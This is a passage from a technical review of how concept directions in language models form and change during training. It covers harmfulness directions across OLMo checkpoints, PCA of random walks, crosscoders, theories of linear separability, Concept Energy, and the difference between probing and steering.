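The relations between the category directions changed most between the start of training and step 100,000. They then stayed fairly stable while the directions themselves continued to move, as we would expect from a shared rotation. In the first stage of assistant training, however, the privacy violation and hate speech directions moved closer to the general harmfulness direction. Rotation alone cannot explain this, but a larger shift shared by all the harmful prompts could, because it would make every pair of directions more alike.

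The length of the directions rose early, then fell, and was fairly stable by steps 100,000 to 200,000. Maruyama and Pace suggest that training fixes the length of the directions first and their orientation later. But the average hidden states followed almost the same course, and the spread around them shrank by several orders of magnitude. The change in length therefore probably reflects the scale of the hidden states, and is weak evidence about harmfulness unless we divide the length by the spread within each group.

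They also tested each direction on other checkpoints. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 separated the original test prompts well throughout pretraining but poorly after the assistant training, while directions from about step 80,000 onwards separated them well in both stages. A direction can do well on this kind of test even when its cosine is low. For example, with a concept strength of $s=16$ and equal noise in all dimensions, a direction with a cosine of 0.3 to the true one puts 88% of new pairs in the right order.

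Finally, Maruyama and Pace added directions from six checkpoints to the hidden states of the finished assistant. Without this intervention, the assistant refused about 32% of a mixed set of prompts. The earliest directions were so long that they made the output incoherent, and even after rescaling they did not control refusal as expected. Directions from step 100,000 onwards had modest effects, and those from after the assistant training had much stronger effects. Pushing the hidden states towards harmfulness could raise refusals to nearly 100%, but pushing them away from it lowered refusals only a little. Refusal is an imperfect measure of whether a model detects harm, since it may do so without refusing.

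An early checkpoint may have had a usable concept direction even if that direction fails in the finished model. If the coordinate system rotated during later training, the same direction would represent something else in the finished model. Steering the early checkpoint itself would avoid this problem, as would aligning the direction to the finished model's coordinates before testing it there.

### Orderly paths from random walks

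High cosines between neighbouring checkpoints and low ones between distant checkpoints are less informative than they look. Suppose a direction starts at zero and changes by an independent random step of the same size each time. In many dimensions the steps are nearly at right angles, so the cosine between its positions after $s$ and $t$ steps, with $s<t$, is about

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s}\,\sqrt{t}}=\sqrt{\frac{s}{t}}.$$

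The cosine between the concept directions is 0.95 for steps 90,000 and 100,000, 0.71 for steps 100,000 and 200,000, and 0.33 for steps 100,000 and 900,000. A chart of these cosines has a bright diagonal that fades with distance, much like the chart for OLMo. Maruyama and Pace acknowledge that uneven spacing between checkpoints can also create apparent boundaries.

PCA makes random movement look even more organised. Researchers sometimes collect a vector from every checkpoint, apply PCA to the collection and plot the path along the first two components. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what such a plot shows when the path is random. With many steps and many more dimensions than steps, the $k$th component accounts for a share

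$$\rho_k=\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

of the variance. That is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second, although the walk has no preferred direction. Over a walk of $n$ steps, the position along the $k$th component at step $t$ is proportional to $\cos(\pi kt/n)$. The first component therefore runs smoothly from one extreme to the other, the second goes out and back, and a plot of one against the other is a parabola. A reader could easily take its turning point for a transition between two phases of training.

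Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared random walks with the path of the weights of ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier, during 150,000 steps of training. In PCA, the path looked much like a random walk, except that the first component had a larger share of the variance, as it would if the walk also drifted steadily in one direction. This larger share shows that the training wasn't purely random, but the smooth curves don't, because PCA of a random walk produces them too.

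The result is about weights, but the mathematics applies to any sequence of vectors built up from independent steps, including concept directions. A researcher who plots the path of a concept direction should therefore plot a null model beside it, such as a random walk with the same step lengths. Mean differences computed with random labels provide a second null model, since they come from the same checkpoints and undergo the same changes of scale. Only features of the concept's path that are absent from both null models need an explanation.

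### Change across layers

The direction also changes from layer to layer within a single checkpoint, which affects studies that keep the layer fixed. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) computed mean differences at every layer for 17 concepts in 29 finished models, using about 250 contrast pairs per concept. It divided the layers into segments, each around a peak in how well the concept separates the two sides of the pairs, and compared the directions at the start and end of each segment. The absolute cosine between these directions averaged 0.285 and was below 0.5 for 91.5% of the combinations of concept and model.

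Henry also measured the noise by splitting the pairs in half, which studies of checkpoints rarely do. At the layers with the best separation, the cosine between the two halves' directions averaged 0.970 across seven models. Noise of that size would barely affect the result. But, as Henry notes, the estimates are probably noisier at the start of a segment, where nobody has measured the agreement between halves. If the cosine between halves were 0.5 there, correcting for noise would raise the figure from 0.285 to about 0.41. For noise to explain the whole change, that cosine would have to be as low as 0.08.

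The exact average cosine means little because it depends on how the method divides the layers. Shorter segments leave less room for change and have higher cosines. The paper is the work of one independent researcher, and its second version withdraws several claims from the first. Removing the direction just after a segment reduced the concept's separation more than removing the direction at the peak in 69% of cases. It did better than removing the direction from other layers at a similar depth in only 53% of cases, which is indistinguishable from chance. The evidence that the direction changes across layers is therefore stronger than the evidence that the layer where it settles is special.

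A fixed layer may not capture the same stage of processing at every checkpoint. If the network starts to form a concept at layer 10 instead of layer 15, the direction at layer 12 could change a lot. Repeating the comparison at several layers would reveal this.

### Crosscoders

All the methods so far begin with a concept that the researcher has chosen. A crosscoder instead learns a dictionary of features from the hidden states of several checkpoints together. It extends the sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For a text position $x$ with hidden state $h_t(x)$ at checkpoint $t$, a crosscoder computes

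$$f(x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_t E_t\,h_t(x)+b\Big),\qquad \hat h_t(x)=D_t\,f(x)+b_t.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a non-linear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. The activations $f(x)$ are the same for all checkpoints, but each checkpoint has its own matrices $E_t$ and $D_t$. In its simplest form, training minimises

$$\sum_t\lVert h_t(x)-\hat h_t(x)\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_t\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert D_{t,i}\rVert.$$

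The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second keeps the number of active features small. Column $D_{t,i}$ is the direction of feature $i$ at checkpoint $t$, and its length shows how strongly the feature is present there. A feature that helps only at late checkpoints has columns close to zero at early ones.

Crosscoders match features by the texts that activate them, so the match holds even if the coordinate system rotates between checkpoints. The rotation becomes part of $E_t$ and $D_t$. The feature directions still rotate, so a low cosine between $D_{s,i}$ and $D_{t,i}$, like any other low cosine between checkpoints, could come from a change in the feature's direction relative to other features or from a rotation of the whole coordinate system.

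Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B across 32 checkpoints. They found two main kinds of feature. Some existed in the randomly initialized network, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then gradually faded. Others began to form around step 1,000, some gradually and some abruptly, and peaked at various times after that. Most of these later features persisted.

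More complex features tended to appear later. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous word appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and features that recognise a repeated sequence mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Ge and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 features. The ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time of each feature's peak, so complexity accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in timing.

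They found that features turned sharply around step 1,000, with directions before and after nearly at right angles, and then changed direction more slowly until the end of training. But the published averages are for features that began to form around that step. Before then, these features' columns in the dictionary were short, and the direction of a very short vector is mostly noise. Much of the apparent turn could therefore be features gaining a direction for the first time. This problem doesn't affect the slower change after step 1,000.

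Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, looked at features that models use for a particular task, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. They trained crosscoders on sets of two or three checkpoints from 1-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM. For each feature, they estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would fall if the feature were set to zero. They then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total effect:

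$$\mathrm{RelIE}_{t,i}=\frac{|\mathrm{IE}_{t,i}|}{\sum_{s}|\mathrm{IE}_{s,i}|}.$$

In Pythia, accuracy rose from near 50% to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, but the features continued to change long after accuracy levelled off. The features that mattered at 1 billion tokens mostly detected particular words or fragments, such as "woman". By 4 billion, they included a detector of plural nouns for people. Its shares were 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. A detector of prepositions had a share of 0.99 at the last checkpoint. In BLOOM, which was trained on many languages, features shared across languages replaced detectors for single languages, though less so for Arabic and Hindi.

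Bayazit and colleagues approximated the effects using gradients, and people's interpretations of the features are partly subjective. The shares also don't measure the absolute size of an effect, so a feature with a share of 0.99 at one checkpoint may still matter less at that checkpoint than other features do.

Both studies find important changes in Pythia's first few thousand steps. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) also finds an early change in the unembedding vectors, which turn final hidden states into predictions. In three Pythia models, these vectors reorganised most between steps 512 and 1,600, and the peak exceeded what the paper's null models produced. Pythia's learning rate stops rising at step 1,430, within this window, so the training schedule may account for part of the timing. In OLMo-2-7B, the peak came between steps 9,000 and 28,000, a similar fraction of training, so the change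 does not happen around step 1,000 in every model.

The choice of checkpoints can determine which kinds of features a dictionary contains. In *Learning to Read Out*, 24% of the features in the main Pythia-1B dictionary peaked early and then faded. The share was 0.02% when the dictionary covered only the checkpoints from step 256 onwards.

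## Why concepts become linearly separable during training

Probe accuracy over the course of training shows when a concept becomes linearly separable in the hidden states, but not why. Researchers have attributed the change to the strength of patterns in the data, the mathematics of next-token prediction, the usefulness of a concept for predicting later text, and how often words appear together. Most of this work uses very small networks or fully trained models. Wang and colleagues instead measured, at each checkpoint, how strongly the training loss depends on a concept's directions.

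### Strong patterns first

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) worked out exactly how a deep linear network learns. The network multiplies its input $x$ by one weight matrix to get the hidden state $W^1x$, then multiplies the hidden state by a second matrix to get the output $W^2W^1x$. It can compute only linear functions, but its learning is non-linear because the update to each matrix depends on the current value of the other matrix.

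The inputs are items, such as a canary or an oak, and the outputs are their properties, such as "can fly". Singular value decomposition splits the correlations between items and properties into separate patterns, each with a strength $s$. Saxe and colleagues assume small initial weights, uncorrelated inputs and a low learning rate. The strength of a pattern in the network at time $t$ is then

$$a(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/a_0},$$

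where $a_0$ is its initial value and $\tau$ is a time constant that shrinks as the learning rate grows. This is a sigmoid curve, which starts flat, rises and levels off at $s$. A pattern that starts at a small value $\varepsilon$ comes within $\varepsilon$ of its full strength at

$$t=\frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Both animals can move, both plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own. The distinction between animals and plants is $\sqrt3$ (about 1.73) times as strong as the distinction between the canary and the salmon. If we set the weaker strength to 1 and $\varepsilon$ to 0.001, the learning time is $4.3\tau$ for animals versus plants and $6.9\tau$ for canary versus salmon. The table gives the share of each pattern that the network has learned. The last column is for a shallow network, which has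 a single weight matrix.

| Time | Animal or plant | Canary or salmon | Either, shallow network |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1\tau$ | 2% | 1% | 63% |
| $2\tau$ | 37% | 5% | 86% |
| $3\tau$ | 95% | 29% | 95% |
| $4\tau$ | 99.8% | 75% | 98% |
| $5\tau$ | Over 99.9% | 96% | 99% |

The shallow network learns both patterns at the same rate, without an initial delay. In the deep network, smaller initial weights lengthen the delay but not the rise. The weaker pattern takes $2.2\tau$ to go from 10% to 90% whatever its starting value, but it reaches 50% at $3.5\tau$ when $\varepsilon = 10^{-3}$ and at $6.9\tau$ when $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$. The rise therefore looks more sudden after a longer delay.

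Learning the patterns one at a time also produces temporary errors. At $3\tau$ the network has learned that a salmon is an animal but little about how it differs from a canary, so it gives the salmon about a third of the full value for "can fly". By $5\tau$ this has fallen to about 0.02. A measure of a single property can therefore rise and then fall even though the training data don't change.

Saxe and colleagues show that in hierarchical data, broad distinctions have greater strength than fine ones, so the network learns them earlier. A category may also be too weak to learn at all. Suppose that, among $N_o$ items and $N_f$ features, a category consists of $K_o$ items that tend to share $K_f$ features. Each shared feature occurs with probability $p$ within the category, and features otherwise occur with probability $q$. The network learns the category only if

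$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\cdot\frac{K_oK_f}{\sqrt{N_oN_f}}>1.$$

With 1,000 items, 1,600 features and a first factor of 1, a category with 40 items and 40 features scores 1.26 and passes, while one with 30 of each scores 0.71 and fails.

These formulas don't directly predict probe accuracy, since a probe could tell the four items apart even in the untrained network. The size of the concept in the hidden states grows in proportion to $\sqrt{a(t)}$, and how soon that helps a probe depends on the noise. Saxe and colleagues cite an earlier simulation of a small non-linear network, which also separated animals from plants before it separated birds from fish. A large language model meets few of the assumptions behind the formulas.

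### Next-token prediction

The deep linear network is linear by design, so it can't explain why a non-linear language model would give a concept a single direction. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, look for an explanation in the prediction task. In their model, every word corresponds to a combination of binary concepts, such as royal/not royal and male/female. A context settles some of these concepts and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender.

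The final step of their model is the same as a language model's, so the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are $\lambda\cdot(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king}))$, the inner product of the final hidden state with the difference between the two words' unembedding vectors. Suppose these log-odds are the same in every context that leaves gender open, and the log-odds of "woman" against "man" have the same value. The two unembedding differences then have equal inner products with the hidden states of all those contexts, so their projections onto the subspace spanned by those hidden states are equal.

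This holds if the concepts are independent of each other, but real contexts often shift the odds. "The nurse said that" and "The bishop said that" both leave gender open, but the pronoun that follows will probably differ. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) supports a different part of the argument. It shows that in linear models with fixed context vectors, gradient descent matches the differences between word scores to the log-odds in the data, among words that can follow the context. It does not show whether those log-odds are constant.

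Jiang and colleagues' second argument doesn't need constant log-odds. Some contexts settle the concept completely, so the probability of the wrong word should be zero, which the model can only approach by making its scores ever more extreme. Let $\Delta_c$ be the difference between the unembedding vectors of word pair $c$, and let $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_0$ be the final hidden states of contexts that require the concept to be present and absent. The simplified loss is

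$$\sum_c\Big[\exp(-\Delta_c\cdot\lambda_1)+\exp(\Delta_c\cdot\lambda_0)\Big].$$

Every word pair is trained on the same two hidden states. If these stay fixed, gradient descent turns every $\Delta_c$ towards the direction that separates them with the widest margin, so the cosine between any two differences approaches 1. If the hidden states are also trained, and all the vectors start at right angles and equal in length, $\lambda_1-\lambda_0$ comes to point in the same direction as the differences.

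The theorem describes the limit of infinite training, so it can't be used to predict when concepts form or in what order. It also requires suitable contexts. In an example with three concepts, when the model learned only from contexts about the first two, the direction of the second depended on the value of the first. The model needed a wider range of contexts to separate the two.

In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosines between differences for the same concept were at least 0.97. The evidence from LLaMA-2-7B is much weaker. Jiang and colleagues averaged the difference in last hidden state between sentences in two languages and compared it with the unembedding differences for 27 concepts. The French–Spanish difference aligned best with related concepts, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues tested only the finished model, and their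 argument concerns the last hidden state, whereas most concept studies probe earlier layers.

### Memorising facts before separating true from false

A network may also develop a concept because the concept helps it predict later text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. A model that detects a false statement can then assign a lower probability to the next one being true.

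Their evidence from natural text is weak. In a set of annotated news articles, 2.1% of events were labelled certainly false, and two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as chance would predict. But in this type of annotation, the label usually marks an event reported as not having happened, so the result shows that denials cluster, not that false claims do.

To test the idea under controlled conditions, Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability $\rho$ both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. If there are many possible attributes, knowing which case applies lowers the loss on the second one by

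$$H(\rho)=-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits. The saving is 1 bit when $\rho=0.5$ but only 0.08 bits when $\rho=0.99$, the value in their main experiment.

The one-layer network detects a false statement by comparing the attribute it has memorised with the one it reads. The two nearly cancel when they match. Suppose the hidden state after a true statement is $(1,0,0)$, and after four false ones it is $(1,2,0)$, $(1,-2,0)$, $(1,0,2)$ and $(1,0,-2)$. The true statement's hidden state is the average of the other four, so no plane separates it from them. The network then normalises each hidden state by dividing it by its length. This leaves the first coordinate at 1 for the true statement but reduces it to about 0.45 for the false ones, so a threshold on that coordinate separates them. In the trained network, too, linear classifiers succeeded after normalisation, but before it they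 did no better than always guessing the majority class.

Training had two phases. Within 1,000 batches, the network had memorised the facts and predicted the correct attribute in over 99% of the true sequences. It was just as confident of the correct attribute in false sequences, where that prediction was usually wrong. A linear probe abruptly began to separate true from false only after about 7,500 batches, or a million examples. The network became less confident in false sequences at about the same time. A higher $\rho$ delayed the change, as might be expected from the smaller saving, and the probe never succeeded when there were no false sequences.

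The theory explains the order better than it explains the delay. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that three large gradient steps are enough to produce the necessary weights in a simplified version of the network, so the delay of several thousand batches is an experimental finding that the proof does not predict.

Small transformers with a more standard design went through the same two phases on simple English facts, such as where a person works. Each network was trained on only one kind of fact, so the experiment doesn't show that a direction for truth would generalize to other kinds. In a one-layer model, the probe's accuracy rose, dipped and rose again, so a threshold criterion might have dated the concept's formation to the first, temporary rise.

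In the fully trained Llama-3-8B, the correct answer was about 4.6 times less likely when a statement followed two false sentences than when it followed two true ones. This fits the hypothesis, but a model that only imitates the pattern of wrong answers in its prompt would do the same. Ravfogel and colleagues offer only a preliminary analysis of the pretraining of large models.

### How often terms appear together

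Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, had access to the training data of large models and could count how often the models had seen particular facts. They studied 25 relations, such as a country and its largest city. For each relation they approximated the model's own calculation by

$$F(h)\approx Wh+b,$$

where $h$ is the hidden state of the subject at a middle layer and $F(h)$ is the final hidden state from which the model predicts the object. They computed $W$ and $b$ from the model's derivatives on eight examples. This is a different kind of linearity from a probe's, since it maps each subject to its object instead of dividing texts into two groups.

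Their main measure was how often editing a subject with this map made the model give another subject's answer. This rate had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of times a relation's subjects and objects had appeared in the same training sequence, compared with 0.66 for subject frequency alone and 0.59 for object frequency alone. Above a certain number of joint appearances, the edits worked more than 90% of the time on average.

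| Model | Joint appearances needed | Checkpoints tested |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | About 1,000 | Eight |
| GPT-J (6B) | About 2,000 | Final model only |
| OLMo-1B | About 4,000 | Eight |

The thresholds for the OLMo models held at every checkpoint. If a relation's pairs appear together 20 times per billion training tokens on average, OLMo-7B would reach its threshold after 50 billion tokens and OLMo-1B after 200 billion. If they appear together twice per billion, OLMo-7B would need 500 billion tokens and OLMo-1B 2 trillion. Some relations became linear below the threshold, so these figures are closer to likely upper limits than to exact predictions.

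In the deep linear network, we would expect a pattern to be learned after a roughly fixed number of appearances. The time it takes to learn a pattern, multiplied by the pattern's strength $s$, is $\tau\ln(s/\varepsilon)$, which varies little with $s$. If strength is proportional to frequency, a rare pattern needs about as many appearances as a common one, but takes longer to reach that number.

The study didn't vary the frequencies experimentally, so something else could explain why common relations are more linear. Common relations may also be simpler or appear in clearer sentences, and the model's accuracy on a relation was strongly correlated with linearity too. The first checkpoint came after 41 billion tokens (step 10,000 for OLMo-7B), so the study can't show whether a relation becomes linear suddenly or gradually early in training.

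Individual examples seem to matter much less than their number. Konz and colleagues removed the 10,000 images that had most influenced their probes' predictions and retrained the image classifier from scratch. New probes for snakes and texture were as accurate as before. The full training set contained only about 2,200 snake images, so the network may have lost many of them and still learned to recognize snakes, perhaps from features that snakes share with other animals.

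### What the accounts predict

| Account | Sudden onset | Order of concepts | Tests on large language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saxe and colleagues | Yes, with small initial weights | Stronger and broader patterns first | None |
| Jiang and colleagues | No prediction | No prediction | Finished LLaMA-2-7B |
| Ravfogel and colleagues | Yes, in small transformers | Facts before truth | Finished Llama-3-8B, preliminary work on checkpoints |
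| Merullo and colleagues | A threshold in the data, not in time | Frequent relations first | OLMo checkpoints, finished GPT-J |

Predictions about the order in which concepts emerge are easier to test than predictions about sudden onsets. A steep curve can come from PCA's detection threshold or the choice of time scale, so it is weak support for any of these accounts. To test the order, a researcher could count how often each concept appears in the training data and predict the order of onsets before fitting any probes. A better test would be to train two networks on data that differ only in how common one concept is.

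### Concept Energy

Wang and colleagues study the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to the hidden state, which shows how the loss would change if the hidden state moved slightly in any direction. They ask how much of this gradient lies in the directions that a probe uses.

Let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the probe's $k$ directions in a $d$-dimensional hidden state, and let $g$ be the gradient at one token position. The probe's share of the squared gradient, summed over many positions, is

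$$\pi=\frac{\sum\lVert U^\top g\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert g\rVert^2}.$$

Optimization Engagement compares this on a logarithmic scale with $k/d$, the average share for random directions, and Concept Energy subtracts the result for a control probe trained on random labels:

$$\mathrm{OE}=\log_2\frac{\pi}{k/d},\qquad \mathrm{CE}=\mathrm{OE}_{\text{real}}-\mathrm{OE}_{\text{control}}.$$

For part of speech in Pythia-410M, $k=15$ and $d=1{,}024$, so the random share is about 1.5%. If the real probe's directions received 3% of the squared gradient and the control probe's received 2%, Concept Energy would be $\log_2(3/2)$, or 0.58. The random share cancels because both probes have the same number of directions.

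The actual values were often smaller. From step 64 onwards, the median for part of speech in this model was 0.38, so the real probe's directions received about 30% more of the gradient than the control's. For verb meanings, the median was 0.10, or about 7% more.

Concept Energy squares the gradient, which removes its sign, so it doesn't show which way training is pushing the hidden state. Two texts that pull the hidden state in opposite directions both add to the total. A high value could mean that training is forming the concept, or that later layers already depend on the directions it measures. Wang and colleagues caution that the measure isn't evidence that the model uses the concept.

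### Whether the energy peaks first

Wang and colleagues measured 12 concepts at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. Five were statistics of word frequency and word sequence, four were grammatical, and three concerned names and word meanings. None was as abstract as moral wrongness. Concept Energy was close to zero during the first 32 training steps. From step 64 on, it was positive in 87% of the measurements in Pythia-410M and 90% in Pythia-1B.

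They then compared the timing of Concept Energy with the steepest rise in selectivity, counting two events as simultaneous if they were less than half a checkpoint interval apart. The first clear energy peak came before the steepest rise for 11 of the 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and for 9 in Pythia-1B. Other ways of dating the energy, such as by its highest point or by the step at which half the area under its positive part had accumulated, gave weaker results.

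| Energy event | Pythia-410M: earlier / same / later | Pythia-1B: earlier / same / later |
|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Highest point | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half of the area | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

The half-area date tends to be late because many concepts still have positive energy long after their first peak. Wang and colleagues chose the first peak because their hypothesis concerns the first time the loss acts on a concept. This choice is reasonable, but it favours the hypothesis whenever a curve has several peaks, as about 45% of the layer curves in each model did.

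Part of speech is the clearest case because it had exactly one peak in every layer of both models. That peak coincided with the steepest rise in Pythia-410M and came after it in Pythia-1B. For verb meanings and the probability of a word given the previous one, the peak in Pythia-410M preceded the steepest rise by a factor of more than 50 in training steps, two of the largest leads in that model. But most of their layer curves had several peaks, and chance fluctuations may have produced some of the early ones. Word statistics are especially prone to this because their probes have a single direction, and random variation is nearly four times as large with one direction as with 15. This explanation does not fit every lead. The energy for how strongly neighbouring words are associated also peaked well before the steepest rise, and most of its layer curves had only one peak.

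The result therefore supports the idea that the loss responds early to many concepts, but not that it generally does so before a probe can read them. Most of the peaks for grammar and meaning fell between steps 64 and 1,000, while Pythia's learning rate was still rising, so the training schedule may have influenced their timing. Wang and colleagues note that they studied only two sizes of one model family, and that a probe's directions can include features that merely correlate with a concept and miss anything non-linear.

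### Centring and other checks

Wang and colleagues checked whether the mean hidden state affected the result by repeating the Pythia-410M analysis without subtracting it before training the probes. The energy still led for 11 concepts and was simultaneous for one, and the correlation between the old and new energy values was at least 0.81 for each concept. The size of the leads was less stable. For the distance between a word and the word it depends on grammatically, the energy led by a factor of 6.7 with the mean subtracted and 2.6 without.

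Centring the targets, the values a probe has to predict, mattered more. The average log-probability of a single word was $-6.93$, but the probe's constant term could move only about 1.5 in the time available. When neither the hidden states nor the targets were centred, the weights made up the difference by pointing along the mean hidden state, which raised the control probe's engagement. When only the hidden states were centred, the weights could no longer do this, and the predictions were worse than guessing the average. Centring the targets solved both problems.

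Subtracting the control also made the measure less sensitive to poor probes. With 1/64 of the training data, peak Optimization Engagement for part of speech was about three times its full-data value in the median layer, while peak Concept Energy was only 6% higher. Using raw probe scores instead of selectivity changed the counts slightly, to 10 earlier in both models. Selectivity for two grammatical concepts was negative at every checkpoint because word identity made the random labels easier to predict than the real ones, so their timing deserves less weight.

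### Subject–verb agreement

For one concept, Wang and colleagues also compared the energy with the model's behaviour. They used a probe to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural from text such as "The keys to the cabinet", where a noun that differs in number from the subject comes between the subject and the verb. They measured behaviour separately, by testing whether Pythia-410M preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones.

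Decodability rose most steeply near step 297, the energy first peaked near step 357, and behaviour improved most steeply near step 1,414. The first two count as simultaneous, so here the energy peak preceded the improvement in behaviour but not the rise in decodability. The probe's early rise may also reflect a simpler cue than agreement. A classifier that uses only the last word before the verb scores 84.7%, and the probe reached 93% only after about 1,000 steps. If onset were defined as the step at which the probe beats that classifier, the gap between decodability and behaviour could be much smaller.

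Behaviour and decodability can also diverge later in training. Pythia-410M's predictions were closest to plain word frequencies at step 256 and then moved away from them, while a probe could still read a word's frequency from the hidden states. The first energy peak came before the closest match in all six comparisons (single words, pairs and triples in both models).

The deep linear network gives a simple reason to expect part of this sequence. For a pattern of strength $s$, of which the network has learned $a$ so far, the gradient at the hidden layer is proportional to $\sqrt a\,(s-a)$. This is small at first because the network has barely learned the pattern, and at the end because little error remains. It peaks when $a=s/3$, which is also when the concept grows fastest in the hidden states. The output improves fastest slightly later, when $a=s/2$. This matches Concept Energy only approximately,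 because Concept Energy measures a share of the gradient rather than its size.

In the canary and salmon example, however, the delay between the two moments is only about 11%, whereas in Pythia-410M behaviour improved fastest at about four times the step at which the energy peaked. The simple model can explain why the energy and decodability of agreement rose together, but most of the delay before behaviour improved must have another cause, such as the later layers learning to use the information or the difference between the two sets of test sentences.

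## Whether an extractable concept can steer the model or is used by it

A probe can detect anger in a model's hidden states even if adding the anger direction to those states doesn't make the model's replies angrier. The model may also not use this information when it generates an ordinary reply. Researchers therefore need separate tests for whether a concept can be extracted, whether it can steer the model, and whether the model uses it.

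| Property | Test |
|---|---|
| The concept is readable | A linear rule predicts it from new hidden states better than suitable controls |
| The concept is steerable | Adding its direction changes the output as intended, and does so better than a random vector of the same length |
| The model uses the concept | Removing it from the hidden states changes the ordinary output more than removing the same number of random directions |

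### How a concept can have one property without the others

A probe's accuracy depends on where the hidden states of different texts lie, while the effect of steering depends on what the later layers compute from them. Let $f(h)$ be the log-odds that the model gives an angry reply instead of a calm one. Adding a small multiple $\alpha$ of a direction $v$ changes it by

$$f(h+\alpha v)-f(h)\approx\alpha\,\nabla f(h)\cdot v.$$

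Nothing on the right-hand side measures how well $v$ separates angry texts from calm ones.

Suppose a hidden state $h = (h_1, h_2, h_3)$ equals $(c, c, 0)$ for every ordinary text, where $c$ is $+1$ if the text is angry and $-1$ if it is calm. The later layers compute $f = 2h_2 + 2h_3$.

| Direction | Accuracy of a probe along it | Effect of adding it | Effect of erasing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0,0)$ | 100% | None | None |
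| $(0,1,0)$ | 100% | $f$ rises by 2 | $f$ is 0 for every text |
| $(0,0,1)$ | 50% | $f$ rises by 2 | None |

A probe can read anger from the first coordinate, but the later layers make no use of it there. A network may carry such information because an earlier layer used it, or because encoding a word's identity also encodes it. The third coordinate never varies in ordinary texts, so a probe can't read anger from it and the model doesn't rely on it, but increasing it makes the replies angry. A researcher who found this direction by trial and error would learn little about how the model normally produces an angry reply.

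Erasing can also miss a concept that the model uses. If the later layers compute the sign of $h_1 + h_2$ instead, either coordinate is enough, so erasing one at a time doesn't change the output. A network may also use a concept that no linear rule can detect, such as whether two signs agree.

The properties can also appear at different times during training. In Pythia-410M, the steepest rise in a probe's ability to predict the number of the next verb came well before the steepest rise in the model's preference for grammatical sentences.

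### The Intervention Detector

She and colleagues followed both scores and steerability through training in CrystalCoder and Amber, two models with about 7 billion parameters from the LLM360 project. They call their method the Intervention Detector. It has five steps:

1. Fine-tune each checkpoint briefly on dialogues so that it can answer a user.
2. Put short scenarios into a template and record the hidden state at the last token in every layer, using 256 pairs of texts.
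3. Subtract the two hidden states in each pair, normalise the differences and take their first principal component as the concept direction.
4. Compute the inner product of this direction with the hidden states of test texts, which they call the ID score.
5. Multiply the direction by a chosen strength, add it to the hidden states in the last ten layers and examine the output.

They did this for anger, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and disgust, using scenarios written by GPT-4. They also used four sets of multiple-choice questions (OpenBookQA, RACE, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge), where one text in each pair gives the correct answer and the other an incorrect one.

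The anger scores resembled noise in every layer before CrystalCoder was 48% through training, and exceeded 0.8 in the higher layers after 68%. Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of training, when the effect increased sharply, although the model could already express anger at earlier checkpoints when prompted to. Anger and fear became steerable earlier than sadness, surprise and disgust, which still gave weak or inconclusive results at the end of training. The ID scores showed a similar pattern in Amber.

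This design has the advantage of steering each checkpoint with its own direction. In the study of harmfulness in OLMo, Maruyama and Pace added directions from early checkpoints to the finished model, which may be the only reason those directions failed.

She and her colleagues conclude that expressing an emotion and being steerable towards it are distinct abilities, and that steerability emerges as concepts become more linearly separable. Their evidence about separability is indirect because they didn't train linear probes, which they considered too resource-intensive for lightweight monitoring. Without accuracy on held-out texts, we don't know when a linear rule could first detect anger in CrystalCoder, and it may have been long before 48% of training was complete.

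### What the ID score measures

The texts in each pair differ in more than the scenario. The template for an angry scenario ends with "The intensity of anger is:", while its partner names another emotion, such as sadness, in the same place. The emotion's name also appears at the beginning of each text. A classifier that uses only the words would therefore score 100%, and the hidden states at the final colon could differ just because they retain one recent word. The question sets have the same problem, because the template refers to the probability that the statement is true when the answer is correct, and to the probability that it is false when the answer is incorrect.

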